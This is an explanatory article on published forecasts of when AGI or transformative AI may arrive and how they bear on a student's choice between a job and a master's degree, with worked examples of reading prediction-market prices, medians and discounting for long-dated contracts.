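# Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and advice on when to enter a career

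## The decision and the terms it needs

A student might have to choose, in December 2026, between a job and a two-year master's degree, both starting in January 2027. Ordinarily, the student would weigh the fees and two years of lost wages against the better jobs the degree might lead to. But the degree ends in December 2028, so it could benefit the student's career only from 2029, and some forecasters think AI may by then do much of the work that the degree trains people to do.

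Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and society are at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. A timeline is a person's or group's set of probabilities for when a stated milestone will arrive.

At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace an AI company's human researchers in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. At the late end, a panel of experts convened by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 for AGI, as cited by Lee (2026) in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's AGI must outperform experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost, so part of the 23-year gap comes from the difference in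 milestones.

### What a contract price suggests

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. The contracts are usually binary, so a Yes contract on "AGI before 2030" pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2030 and nothing otherwise, while a No contract does the reverse. A price of 30 cents for the Yes contract suggests a 30% chance that AGI will arrive before 2030.

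For a trader who believes the chance is 30%, a Yes contract has an expected value of 0.30 × $1 + 0.70 × $0, or 30 cents, so that trader has no reason to pay more. If the price is 30 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and buys Yes, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is only 20% buys No, which pushes the price down. The price settles where these purchases balance.

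Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* describes how trades work on one large US exchange. Kalshi matches a buyer who will pay 30 cents for Yes with another who will pay 70 cents for No, and whoever is right receives the combined dollar. The prices on offer for Yes and No usually add up to slightly more than $1, and the excess is the spread. If Yes costs 32 cents and No costs 71, the Yes price implies that the event has at most about a 32% chance, and the No price implies at least about 29%, so the market gives a range rather than a single probability. A wide spread usually means that few people are trading.

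A prediction market price suggests an event's probability but does not equal it. *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) applies this interpretation to liquid markets, where a trader can buy or sell without moving the price much. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that in a broad class of models, the price is usually close to the traders' average belief. How close depends mainly on how much traders dislike risk and how far their beliefs differ. But the average belief can still be wrong, and the prices of very low-priced contracts deserve particular suspicion. *The Economics of the Kalshi Prediction Market* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) finds, across more than 300,000 contracts, that low-priced ones win far less often than their buyers need to break even after fees.

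### Markets, play money and forecasting platforms

The main argument for taking prices on Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket seriously is that traders stake real money and lose it when they are wrong. This argument is weaker for questions that few people trade on. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of the volume on Kalshi, according to the Congressional Research Service, and questions about AI share the rest with elections, inflation, film awards and all other topics.

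Other markets use play money. The best known, Manifold, gives each new user 1,000 units of a currency called mana, which can't be exchanged for cash. Prices work the same way as with real money, so at a market chance of 75%, traders are willing to pay up to 75 mana for a return of 100. They compete for reputation rather than income. Anyone can create a question on Manifold, and the creator normally decides the outcome using their own judgement. Moderators intervene only in exceptional cases. This lets people ask about things that no formal test captures well, such as AGI, but it also means that traders are betting partly on what the question's creator thinks AGI is.

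Metaculus is a forecasting platform, though it often appears in lists of prediction markets. A forecasting platform collects probability estimates directly and scores them once the answer is known. Metaculus forecasters buy no shares and stake no money, as the company explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*. The site combines their estimates into a "Community Prediction", a median across users that gives recent forecasts more weight. Leaderboards, tournament prizes and the wish to be right motivate forecasters in place of trading profits.

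Fees, spreads and the cost of tying up money can all distort a market price, but they don't affect a Metaculus forecast, so there is no reason to correct a Metaculus date for them. However, a trader who is sure that a market is wrong can bet a large sum on that view, while a confident Metaculus user still counts as one forecaster among many.

Markets and platforms depend on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when a question has come true. Metaculus compares these rules to a legal contract and follows their text even where the background information on the question page suggests a different answer. If the outcome is too unclear to judge, or the rules don't cover what happened, Metaculus closes the question without scoring anyone. A forecast labelled "AGI" is therefore a forecast that a particular set of conditions will be met. For example, the best-known AGI question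 on Metaculus includes a robotics test, which may not matter to a student planning a desk job. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, also objects that an AI could meet all the conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### Cumulative probability, quartiles and the median

A full timeline covers every date, unlike a contract on "AGI before 2030", which covers only one. It is usually written as a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date. This probability can only stay level or rise as the date moves later, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040.

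The blogger Scott Alexander gives a conveniently short example in *My AI Opinions*. Alexander's test for AGI is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the forecast is a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These three dates are the quartiles. The first is the lower quartile, 2034 is the median date and 2045 is the upper quartile. If each "by" means the end of the year, the forecast looks like this:

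| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | 50% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2045, or never | 25% | – |

Someone with exactly these beliefs would consider 25 cents a fair price for a contract on AGI by the end of 2027, and 50 cents a fair price for one on AGI by the end of 2034, ignoring the cost of waiting for the money.

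The median of Alexander's forecast in the table is 2034, meaning that AGI is as likely to arrive by then as later. If the 25% for 2028 to 2034 is spread evenly over those seven years, the chance that AGI arrives in 2034 itself is a little under 4%. The student needs to know the chance that AGI arrives before the degree ends. That is the 25% for the period up to the end of 2027 plus just under 4% for one more year, or about 29%, which leaves roughly a 71% chance of graduating first. There is also a 25% chance that the student works until at least 2045 without seeing AGI. A plan built around 2034 would overlook both this possibility and the chance that AGI arrives before graduation.

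Unlike a deadline, a median also moves when nothing happens. Suppose January 2028 comes without AGI and Alexander has learned nothing else in the meantime. The probability in the first row of the table drops to zero, and the other three rows, which held 75% between them, must now total 100%, so each grows from a quarter to a third. The new median falls halfway through the 2035–2045 row, at about 2040. One uneventful year has moved the median between five and six years later, even though nobody made a mistake. Real forecasters do learn other things in a year, and that news can easily outweigh this effect in either direction.

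Press coverage easily slips from treating an arrival date as possible to treating it as expected. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks by 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) calls the scenario's conclusion "plausible", then a sentence or two later counts one year to go until "that prophesied AGI moment".

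Each member of a panel has their own median, or even-odds, date, and the published figure is typically the middle one of those dates. A panel median of 2050 means that about half the members have a median date earlier than 2050 and about half have a later one. It doesn't show how far apart the members' dates are or how unsure each member is.

### Career capital and direct work

The student's two options produce different things at different times. Career capital is anything a person can build up now that helps them achieve more later. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) divides it into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and "runway", meaning savings that let someone live for a while without pay. 80,000 Hours writes mainly for people who want to do good with their careers, but the idea applies to anyone. The forum post *Should young EAs really focus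 on career capital* defines it as any resource a person can use to pursue a career goal, and that goal might be a secure income or a medical practice.

Direct work is work that produces the intended result now. For someone worried about AI, it could be testing a model for dangerous behaviour or drafting a law. For someone who wants a good living, it is paid work in their chosen occupation.

Most real options combine career capital and direct work. A first job teaches skills and brings in contacts and savings, sometimes faster than a course does. A master's student may write a thesis that other researchers use straight away, while using up savings that count as runway. It is therefore more useful to compare how much career capital and direct work the student would get from each option, and by when, than to label the degree as career capital and the job as direct work.

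Timing matters because career capital needs time to produce benefits. The *Career capital* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes the value of career capital as roughly proportional to the length of the career that remains. That rule is sensible when a career ends at retirement. If AI may end the useful part of a career sooner, the relevant length is the time until then.

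### Two reasons to care about timing, and two windows

That remaining time is the person's window, the period in which their work can still have the effect they want. Its length depends on what that effect is. Some people want to influence how AI turns out, while many more want to earn a living in a labour market that AI is changing.

The influence window can close before AGI arrives. Lifland and colleagues define their 2027 milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best human research team without AI. For someone who hopes to do technical safety research at such a company, the window may close about then, even if AI hasn't taken over most other office work. If that forecast is right, the student would still be partway through the degree. Someone who works on legislation or international agreements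 might have longer, because governments will still have decisions to make about AI after it can do research. A deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues argue for, would lengthen both windows.

The earnings window depends more on how quickly employers adopt AI. Alexander calls the delay the "diffusion gap" and measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Alexander notes that about 20 years passed between personal computers becoming invaluable in most jobs and being present in them. If AGI came in 2034, these figures would imply a 50% chance that people still held more than half of knowledge-work jobs in 2044.

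That is an average over a very large number of jobs, and the job a particular student enters may differ from it. Some occupations will change long before AI can do 90% of the others, and an employer can stop hiring beginners while keeping its experienced staff. Jobs will also change before AGI arrives. Observer judges that the AI already in use would take more than a decade to work through labour markets and institutions even if all progress stopped today. So the earnings window, like the influence window, can close early for a particular person. It can also stay open well past AGI, for instance where the law requires a human or customers insist on one.

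Two years of study therefore take up very different shares of different windows. If the student wants to work on AI safety and thinks the chance to contribute will last until the end of 2031, the degree takes two of the five years available, or 40%. If the student wants an ordinary profession and expects to practise it for 40 years, the degree takes 5%.

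## Reading the published dates

The student choosing between the job and the degree can quickly find several different dates for AGI. Some of these dates can't be compared with anything. The investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026* in October, and the last of its nine predictions for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the predictions every autumn (of the previous ten, two were right, five partly right and three wrong). But as Lee points out, this one doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would make it right.

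Even forecasters who define their terms define them differently. The AI blogger Zvi notes that people use "timelines" to mean the time until an AI has a particular ability, until it has some effect on the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Before using a forecast, the student has to find out what must happen for it to come true, who made it and when, and whether it depends on some condition.

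### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is probably the most quoted source of an AGI date. About 1,800 people have forecast on it. They estimate when a single, unified software system will be able to do all of the following:

1. Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation by text, images and audio in which judges ask hard questions to tell the AI from a person.
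2. Assemble a model car about as difficult as a 1:8 scale Ferrari kit from written instructions, once someone connects it to suitable robot hardware.
3. Answer exam questions across dozens of academic subjects, scoring at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
4. Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The question resolves when a developer demonstrates such a system or credibly states that it has one, or when a majority of a three-person committee decides that one exists.

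For a student who wants an office job, the second condition makes the test too strict. If AI took over bookkeeping, translation and contract law in 2029 but still couldn't fit the small parts of a model car, the question would stay open. The test is also too loose, because the other three conditions involve exam questions, short programming problems and a two-hour chat. Most jobs require people to keep a project going for weeks, notice when it has gone wrong and decide what to do next, and none of the conditions measures that. 80,000 Hours makes both criticisms and adds that the test doesn't require any new scientific insight. These faults shift the date in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* shows a 76% chance that the answer is yes, but this is very weak evidence because the market has only seven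 traders.

In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By early 2025 the median on Metaculus was April 2030, with quartiles at October 2026 and April 2038. It then moved later, to July 2032 during 2025 and to June 2033 by the end of that October, when the quartiles were October 2028 and June 2045. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours recorded a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. By spring the Metaculus median was slightly earlier, at August 2032. That figure predates the November evidence that moved several other forecasters, so it may be out of date by December. The Metaculus question page shows the current one.

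A second question has an easier test and an earlier date, and press reports sometimes call it "the Metaculus AGI forecast" too. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), posted by the user Anthony, requires a system to pass a simpler Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, answer the maths section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam) from images, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes these tasks as easy for a typical college graduate. It also reports that the forecast moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then to January 2026 about a year later.

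The median forecast on Metaculus was 11 December 2026 in late 2024, 17 October 2027 in late October 2025, and 11 April 2028 in spring 2026, so each time it was about two years away. One reason may be the question's resolution criteria. To qualify, a system must have seen no more than a handful of SAT exams in training, and AI companies rarely publish what they train on. A capable system could fail to settle the question because nobody proves that it qualifies.

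### Contracts on an announcement

The best-known real-money contracts on AGI depend on what OpenAI announces. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where users of a cryptocurrency wallet can trade a Kalshi market, the longest contract resolves to Yes "if OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029". OpenAI is also the source for verifying the outcome. In spring 2026, prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

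For these three contracts, subtracting each price from the next gives a rough chance of an announcement in each period. The last column shows that chance divided by the probability that OpenAI has made no announcement before the period starts.

| Period | Chance of an announcement in this period | Chance if none has come before |
|---|---|---|
| Spring to end of 2026 | 15% | 15% |
| 2027 | 26 − 15 = 11% | 11 ÷ 85 = 13% |
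| 2028 and 2029 | 44 − 26 = 18% | 18 ÷ 74 = 24% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 56% | – |

A 24% chance over two years is about 13% a year, the same as for 2027, so traders were pricing an announcement as about equally likely in each year from 2027 to 2029. If the 18% splits evenly between 2028 and 2029, the chance of an announcement before the student graduates is about 35%. The market had no contract beyond 2029, so it shows only that the median date falls after 2029.

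The subtraction works because traders have a reason to keep the Yes price for a later date at least as high as the Yes price for an earlier one. Suppose Yes on "before 2030" fell to 20 cents while No on "before 2028" cost 74. A trader could buy both for 94 cents. If the announcement came before 2028, the first contract would pay out. If it came in 2028 or 2029, both would. If it had not come by the end of 2029, the second would. The trader would collect at least a dollar in every case, and other people making the same purchase would soon push the prices back into order.

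The contract is a bet on an announcement by OpenAI, not a forecast of AGI. OpenAI could announce AGI early because the word attracts customers and investors. Yes would lose if OpenAI built AGI but avoided the word, or if another company got there first. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once agreed on a private definition of AGI, a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, which has little to do with how a student would use the word. *Jensen Huang Saya [sic] AGI Has Arrived* was the headline of a September 2026 Benzinga article, but Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, so his statement doesn't settle a bet on what OpenAI announces.

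Polymarket has a similar contract for the end of 2026. ClearMarket, which tracks the rules of such contracts, recorded a price of 12% on 3 June 2026 in *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, with only $78,000 traded. It also notes that the contract relies on several sources and has no tie-break if they disagree. An executive's offhand remark in an interview could start an argument over who gets paid. The small volume is another reason to treat the price with caution, and long waits for payment distort prices in ways that need a separate correction.

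Manifold's play-money contracts are more directly about AI itself. *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI first becomes able to pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". About 1,100 people have traded a total of 1.1 million mana on it. The words "high quality" and "adversarial" matter because few people would call GPT-4.5 AGI, yet in a study cited by a commenter on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, participants picked it as the real person 73% of the time when it was prompted to act human.

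The Manifold market's expected year was 2032 in late 2025, 2036 in early 2026 and 2046 by spring. Over roughly the same months, forecasters who publish their reasoning moved their dates earlier. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known AI researchers and forecasters on a roughly shared definition, and everyone it tracks who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The market's 14-year shift to a later date looks more like a problem with the market than a considered change of mind.

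An expected year also differs from a median. It is the average of all possible years, weighted by their probabilities, so a small chance of a very late date makes it much later. The 23 traders on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* have an expected year of about 2036, four years later than the median for the Metaculus question, which settles by the same rules. The difference between the two measures could explain part of that gap.

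On play-money markets, the person responsible for deciding the outcome can also leave. Manifold user RemNi created a series of contracts on whether AGI would arrive before 2026, before 2027 and so on, then deleted the account. The moderator who took over had to choose between two definitions of AGI, an "extreme" Turing test and an AI that could take over a remote worker's job, and expected the second to be harder to meet. The moderator also disclosed having bet heavily against AGI arriving in the next few years. Anyone who had bought shares was by then betting partly on which definition the moderator would choose.

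### An expert panel and an older survey

The panel median of 2050 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the eighth survey, or wave, of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions settled within about a year. Panelists answered the survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

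The panel's test for AGI is demanding. A system on general sale must beat professionals in the top tenth, judged by 2025 performance, at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one such occupation is enough to delay AGI. The panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which is not a direct forecast of its arrival.

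The median expert put that probability at 80%. Only then did the survey ask for dates, on the assumption that it does happen. On that assumption, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the chance without the assumption, multiply each figure by 80%:

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
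| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the panel's figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year.

The conversion is approximate because it multiplies the medians of separate answers. For example, three panellists might each give the chance that AGI will come this century and the chance that, if it does, it will come by 2050. If they answer 100% and 30%, 80% and 90%, and 50% and 50%, the median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 72% and 25%, and the median of those is 30%. The conversion is exact if the panellists who are surest that AGI will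 come also expect it soonest. That pattern seems likely, but checking it would require the individual answers.

Experts in the same survey also estimated how large AI's effects would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, they gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Together, that is a 35% chance of effects at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second is a median. Still, it suggests that many of the experts think AI could transform the economy before it meets their strict definition of AGI.

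The panel's answers are also seven months old. The panellists expected the best AI to complete software tasks of between three and four hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than any other group.

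People also often cite a larger survey of AI researchers, but it dates from 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers who had recently published AI papers when AI would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than humans. According to 80,000 Hours, the median answers were a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. When asked about automating all occupations, the researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Perhaps the respondents assumed people would still prefer humans in some jobs, such as the priesthood, or perhaps they didn't think hard about one of the questions.

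### The AI Futures Project and the METR report

The earliest detailed dates come from the AI Futures Project, which has revised them repeatedly this year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier.

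By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues had changed their minds substantially and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Lifland's own median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This second milestone is much more relevant to a student planning an office career.

The main reason for the change was a report published five days earlier by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on well-specified tests since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, and thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible.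 They judged that most of the acceleration, at a guess about 80%, came from AI helping with the research.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that if AI accounts for about four-fifths of a doubling, it is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because AI research also depends on computing power, which faster staff can't provide. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even under the team's most aggressive model.

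They then extrapolate in several ways:

- One method projects the AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing which ideas are worth testing. It gives July or September 2027, even though it assumes no further acceleration.
- Extending the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's own chart of how much research work AI has taken over gives late 2027.
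- The team also reran its main model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median became February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

The results are close together, but several of the methods use the same METR estimate or other figures from Anthropic, so an error in those figures would shift their results in the same direction. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. And one model assigned a probability of less than 4% to what happened three months later, so it was missing something. Lifland and colleagues guess at what it was but reach no firm conclusion.

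The METR report is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors speed up their own research. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic for its access. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

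Others who take the report seriously have drawn weaker conclusions from it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI), Zvi finds the result unsurprising because AI companies had been describing the same thing for months. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. The student's degree ends in December 2028, so for them this is almost as early as the AI Futures forecast.

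### The objection from company usage data

The most substantial objection comes from records of what AI does at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam looks at the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. Forecasters often take this figure from METR's benchmark or estimate it from a model's general test scores. OpenAI and Google have now published figures for the work their staff give to AI. AI reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

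METR's way of timing tasks explains some of this gap. Its benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, but someone who knows the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 10 still leaves a gap of about threefold.

A constant 33-fold gap wouldn't matter much to the forecasts. It equals about five doublings, and in April Kokotajlo was assuming that the benchmark figure doubles every four months, so real work would be only about 20 months behind. Naam's argument that the gap is growing is more damaging. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecasts.

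Naam also questions what caused the acceleration at Anthropic, part of which was the company catching up with its rivals. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI.

But METR estimates the overall pace of research, while Naam looks at task lengths, so both could be right. A company can speed up its research a great deal by giving AI thousands of short tasks and having people check the results. Naam's task lengths weaken the inference from "AI makes researchers much faster" to "AI replaces researchers in 2027", because a replacement would have to manage long, messy projects unaided. Naam's evidence includes little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so the most alarming and the most reassuring evidence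 come from different companies.

### The forecasts side by side

Almost every row below has its own milestone, so the dates can't be ranked as they stand.

| Forecast | Who made it | When | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 1,700 site users | Spring 2026 | Four easier tests | 50% by April 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | About 1,800 site users | Spring 2026 | Four tests, including robotics | 50% by August 2032 |
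| Kalshi, shown by Solflare | Real-money traders | Spring 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket, shown by ClearMarket | Real-money traders | 3 June 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 12% before 2027 |
| Manifold, *AGI When?* | About 1,100 play-money traders | Spring 2026 | AI can pass a hard Turing test | Expected year 2046 |
| Survey of AI researchers, reported by 80,000 Hours | Thousands of authors | 2023 | AI does every task better or more cheaply | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 |
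| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI replaces human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
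| Zvi | One blogger | November 2026 | AI replaces human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027, without a slowdown |

### How much is definition and how much is disagreement

One way to separate the effect of definitions from disagreement among forecasters is to compare the same forecasters' dates for different milestones. Metaculus users expect AI to pass the weaker test more than four years before the stronger one. In the 2023 survey, changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the same researchers' answers by decades. Definitions can therefore produce very large gaps, at least when people answer quickly.

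The other way is to keep the milestone and change the forecasters. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would pass Metaculus's general AI test by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting team with more interest in AI, gave about the same chance by 2029. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and changed many people's minds, so part of the 19-year difference reflects that news, and the rest is disagreement about the same four conditions.

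The two ends of the range in the opening comparison, 2027 and 2050, are 23 years apart, but the gap is closer to 30 years when the milestones are roughly matched. The AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work closely matches the LEAP definition and, if anything, requires more of the AI. The middle of its 35–65% range puts the even-odds date at about the end of 2027, so changing the milestone moves this end by no more than about a year. Removing the assumption that AGI comes this century moves the panel's even-odds date from 2050 to about 2057.

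Some of that gap still comes from differences in definitions, assumptions and timing. The panel requires a product to be on sale at a reasonable price and most members to accept that it is AGI, while the AI Futures Project requires only that the AI exists and assumes that nobody slows it down. The panellists also answered six months before the METR report. Lifland's median for the AI researcher moved by about three years after that report, but if the panel's date moved as far, the gap would still be well over 20 years. Most of the gap between the earliest and latest forecasts is therefore real disagreement, mainly about whether AI that speeds up research will soon be able to take it over. Definitions matter more for the forecasts in between, where a robotics test or a company's choice of words can shift a date by several years.

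The student can deal with the definitions by choosing the milestone that fits the job. For office work, the student can ignore the model car and OpenAI's announcements and read the two white-collar forecasts. One gives roughly even odds before 2028, and the other gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

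## Correcting a long-dated market price

The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on an OpenAI announcement are the only forecasts in the table that people back with cash. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) gives the usual reason for trusting such prices, which is that in a truly efficient market, no combination of polls or other information predicts the event better than the price. A contract that settles next week can come close to that standard, but one that settles at the end of 2029 may not, because a trader who spots a mistake in the price may have to leave money on the platform for years to profit from it.

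### Money tied up until the contract settles

Suppose a contract settles in four years, and a dollar in a savings account paying 4% a year would grow to about $1.17 by then. A trader who believes the event has a 5% chance expects a Yes contract to pay 5 cents on average. The trader should buy it only if the same money would grow to less than 5 cents in the account, so the most they should pay is 5 ÷ 1.17, or about 4.3 cents.

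A No contract will pay 95 cents on average, so it is worth at most 95 ÷ 1.17, or 81.2 cents. It costs that much when Yes costs 18.8 cents. At any Yes price between 4.3 and 18.8 cents, the savings account returns more on average than either contract. A price of 15 cents could therefore last for years even if everyone believed it was three times too high.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive this no-trade range in general form. Call the belief q, the Yes price p and the growth of a dollar elsewhere b, which is 1.17 here. The trader buys Yes if p is below q/b and buys No if p is above 1 − (1 − q)/b. The distance between these limits is 1 − 1/b, or 14.5 cents in the example, whatever the trader believes. But the range sits in a different place for each belief:

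| Belief | Trader buys Yes below | Trader buys No when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 cents | 18.8 cents |
| 50% | 42.7 cents | 57.3 cents |
| 95% | 81.2 cents | 95.7 cents |

Long waits tend to pull prices towards 50%, because most of the range lies above the true belief for an unlikely event and below it for a likely one. The range is uneven because the two sides have to stake different amounts. Someone who thinks a 20-cent price is too high has to put 80 cents into No, while someone who thinks it is too low puts only 20 cents into Yes. Page and Clemen found the same pattern on the old exchange Intrade, where contracts priced at 20 cents paid out about 15% of the time.

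Traders can also sell early, so anyone who expects the price to move next month doesn't have to wait four years. But they can sell only for what others will pay, and if the price hasn't moved, they gain nothing by selling early.

The 14.5 cents is the width of the range, and the actual error could be much smaller. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimates the error from Polymarket contracts on which one side looked almost certain to win. For months in 2025, No on "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" cost about 96 cents. Few buyers can have thought the chance of Yes was 4%. They wanted a return of about 4% for locking up their money. Across many such contracts, the average discount was between 3% and 7% a year, depending on the method used to pick the highest prices. Those figures also include any remaining doubt about the outcome, so the discount for waiting alone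 may be smaller.

The correction is small for a contract that settles soon. On 3 June, Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement in 2026 stood at 12% and had seven months to run. A No share cost about 88 cents. Adding back 3–7% a year raises the implied chance of No to 90 or 91%, which leaves roughly 9–10% for Yes. This method works only for the expensive side of a lopsided contract. Applying it to both Yes and No would give probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

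In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) finds a smaller effect in simulated markets. Each market had ten traders, all played by the language model GPT-5.2, and an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%. In theory, a two-year wait should have pushed prices about 6 percentage points towards 50%, but it added only 0.72 points to the average error. The effect may be larger in real markets. Maresca left out cautious traders because they had hardly traded in trial runs, but cautious people with savings accounts are the ones who stay out of long-dated markets.

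### What interest on open positions changes

Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions. The rate can change at any time, and only eligible users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250 qualify. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on a list of political events such as the 2028 presidential election. In March 2026 the list included no AI contracts, so money in its OpenAI contract earned nothing.

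In the four-year example, a trader who earns 3.5% on the platform instead of 4% elsewhere gives up only half a percentage point of interest. If that trader puts the probability at 5%, the width of the no-trade range shrinks from 14.5 cents to about 2 cents, with prices from 4.9 to 7.1 cents. This assumes that the price stays roughly level, because the platforms pay interest on a position's current value. Maresca points out that someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price halve earns interest on $250, not on the $500 they paid.

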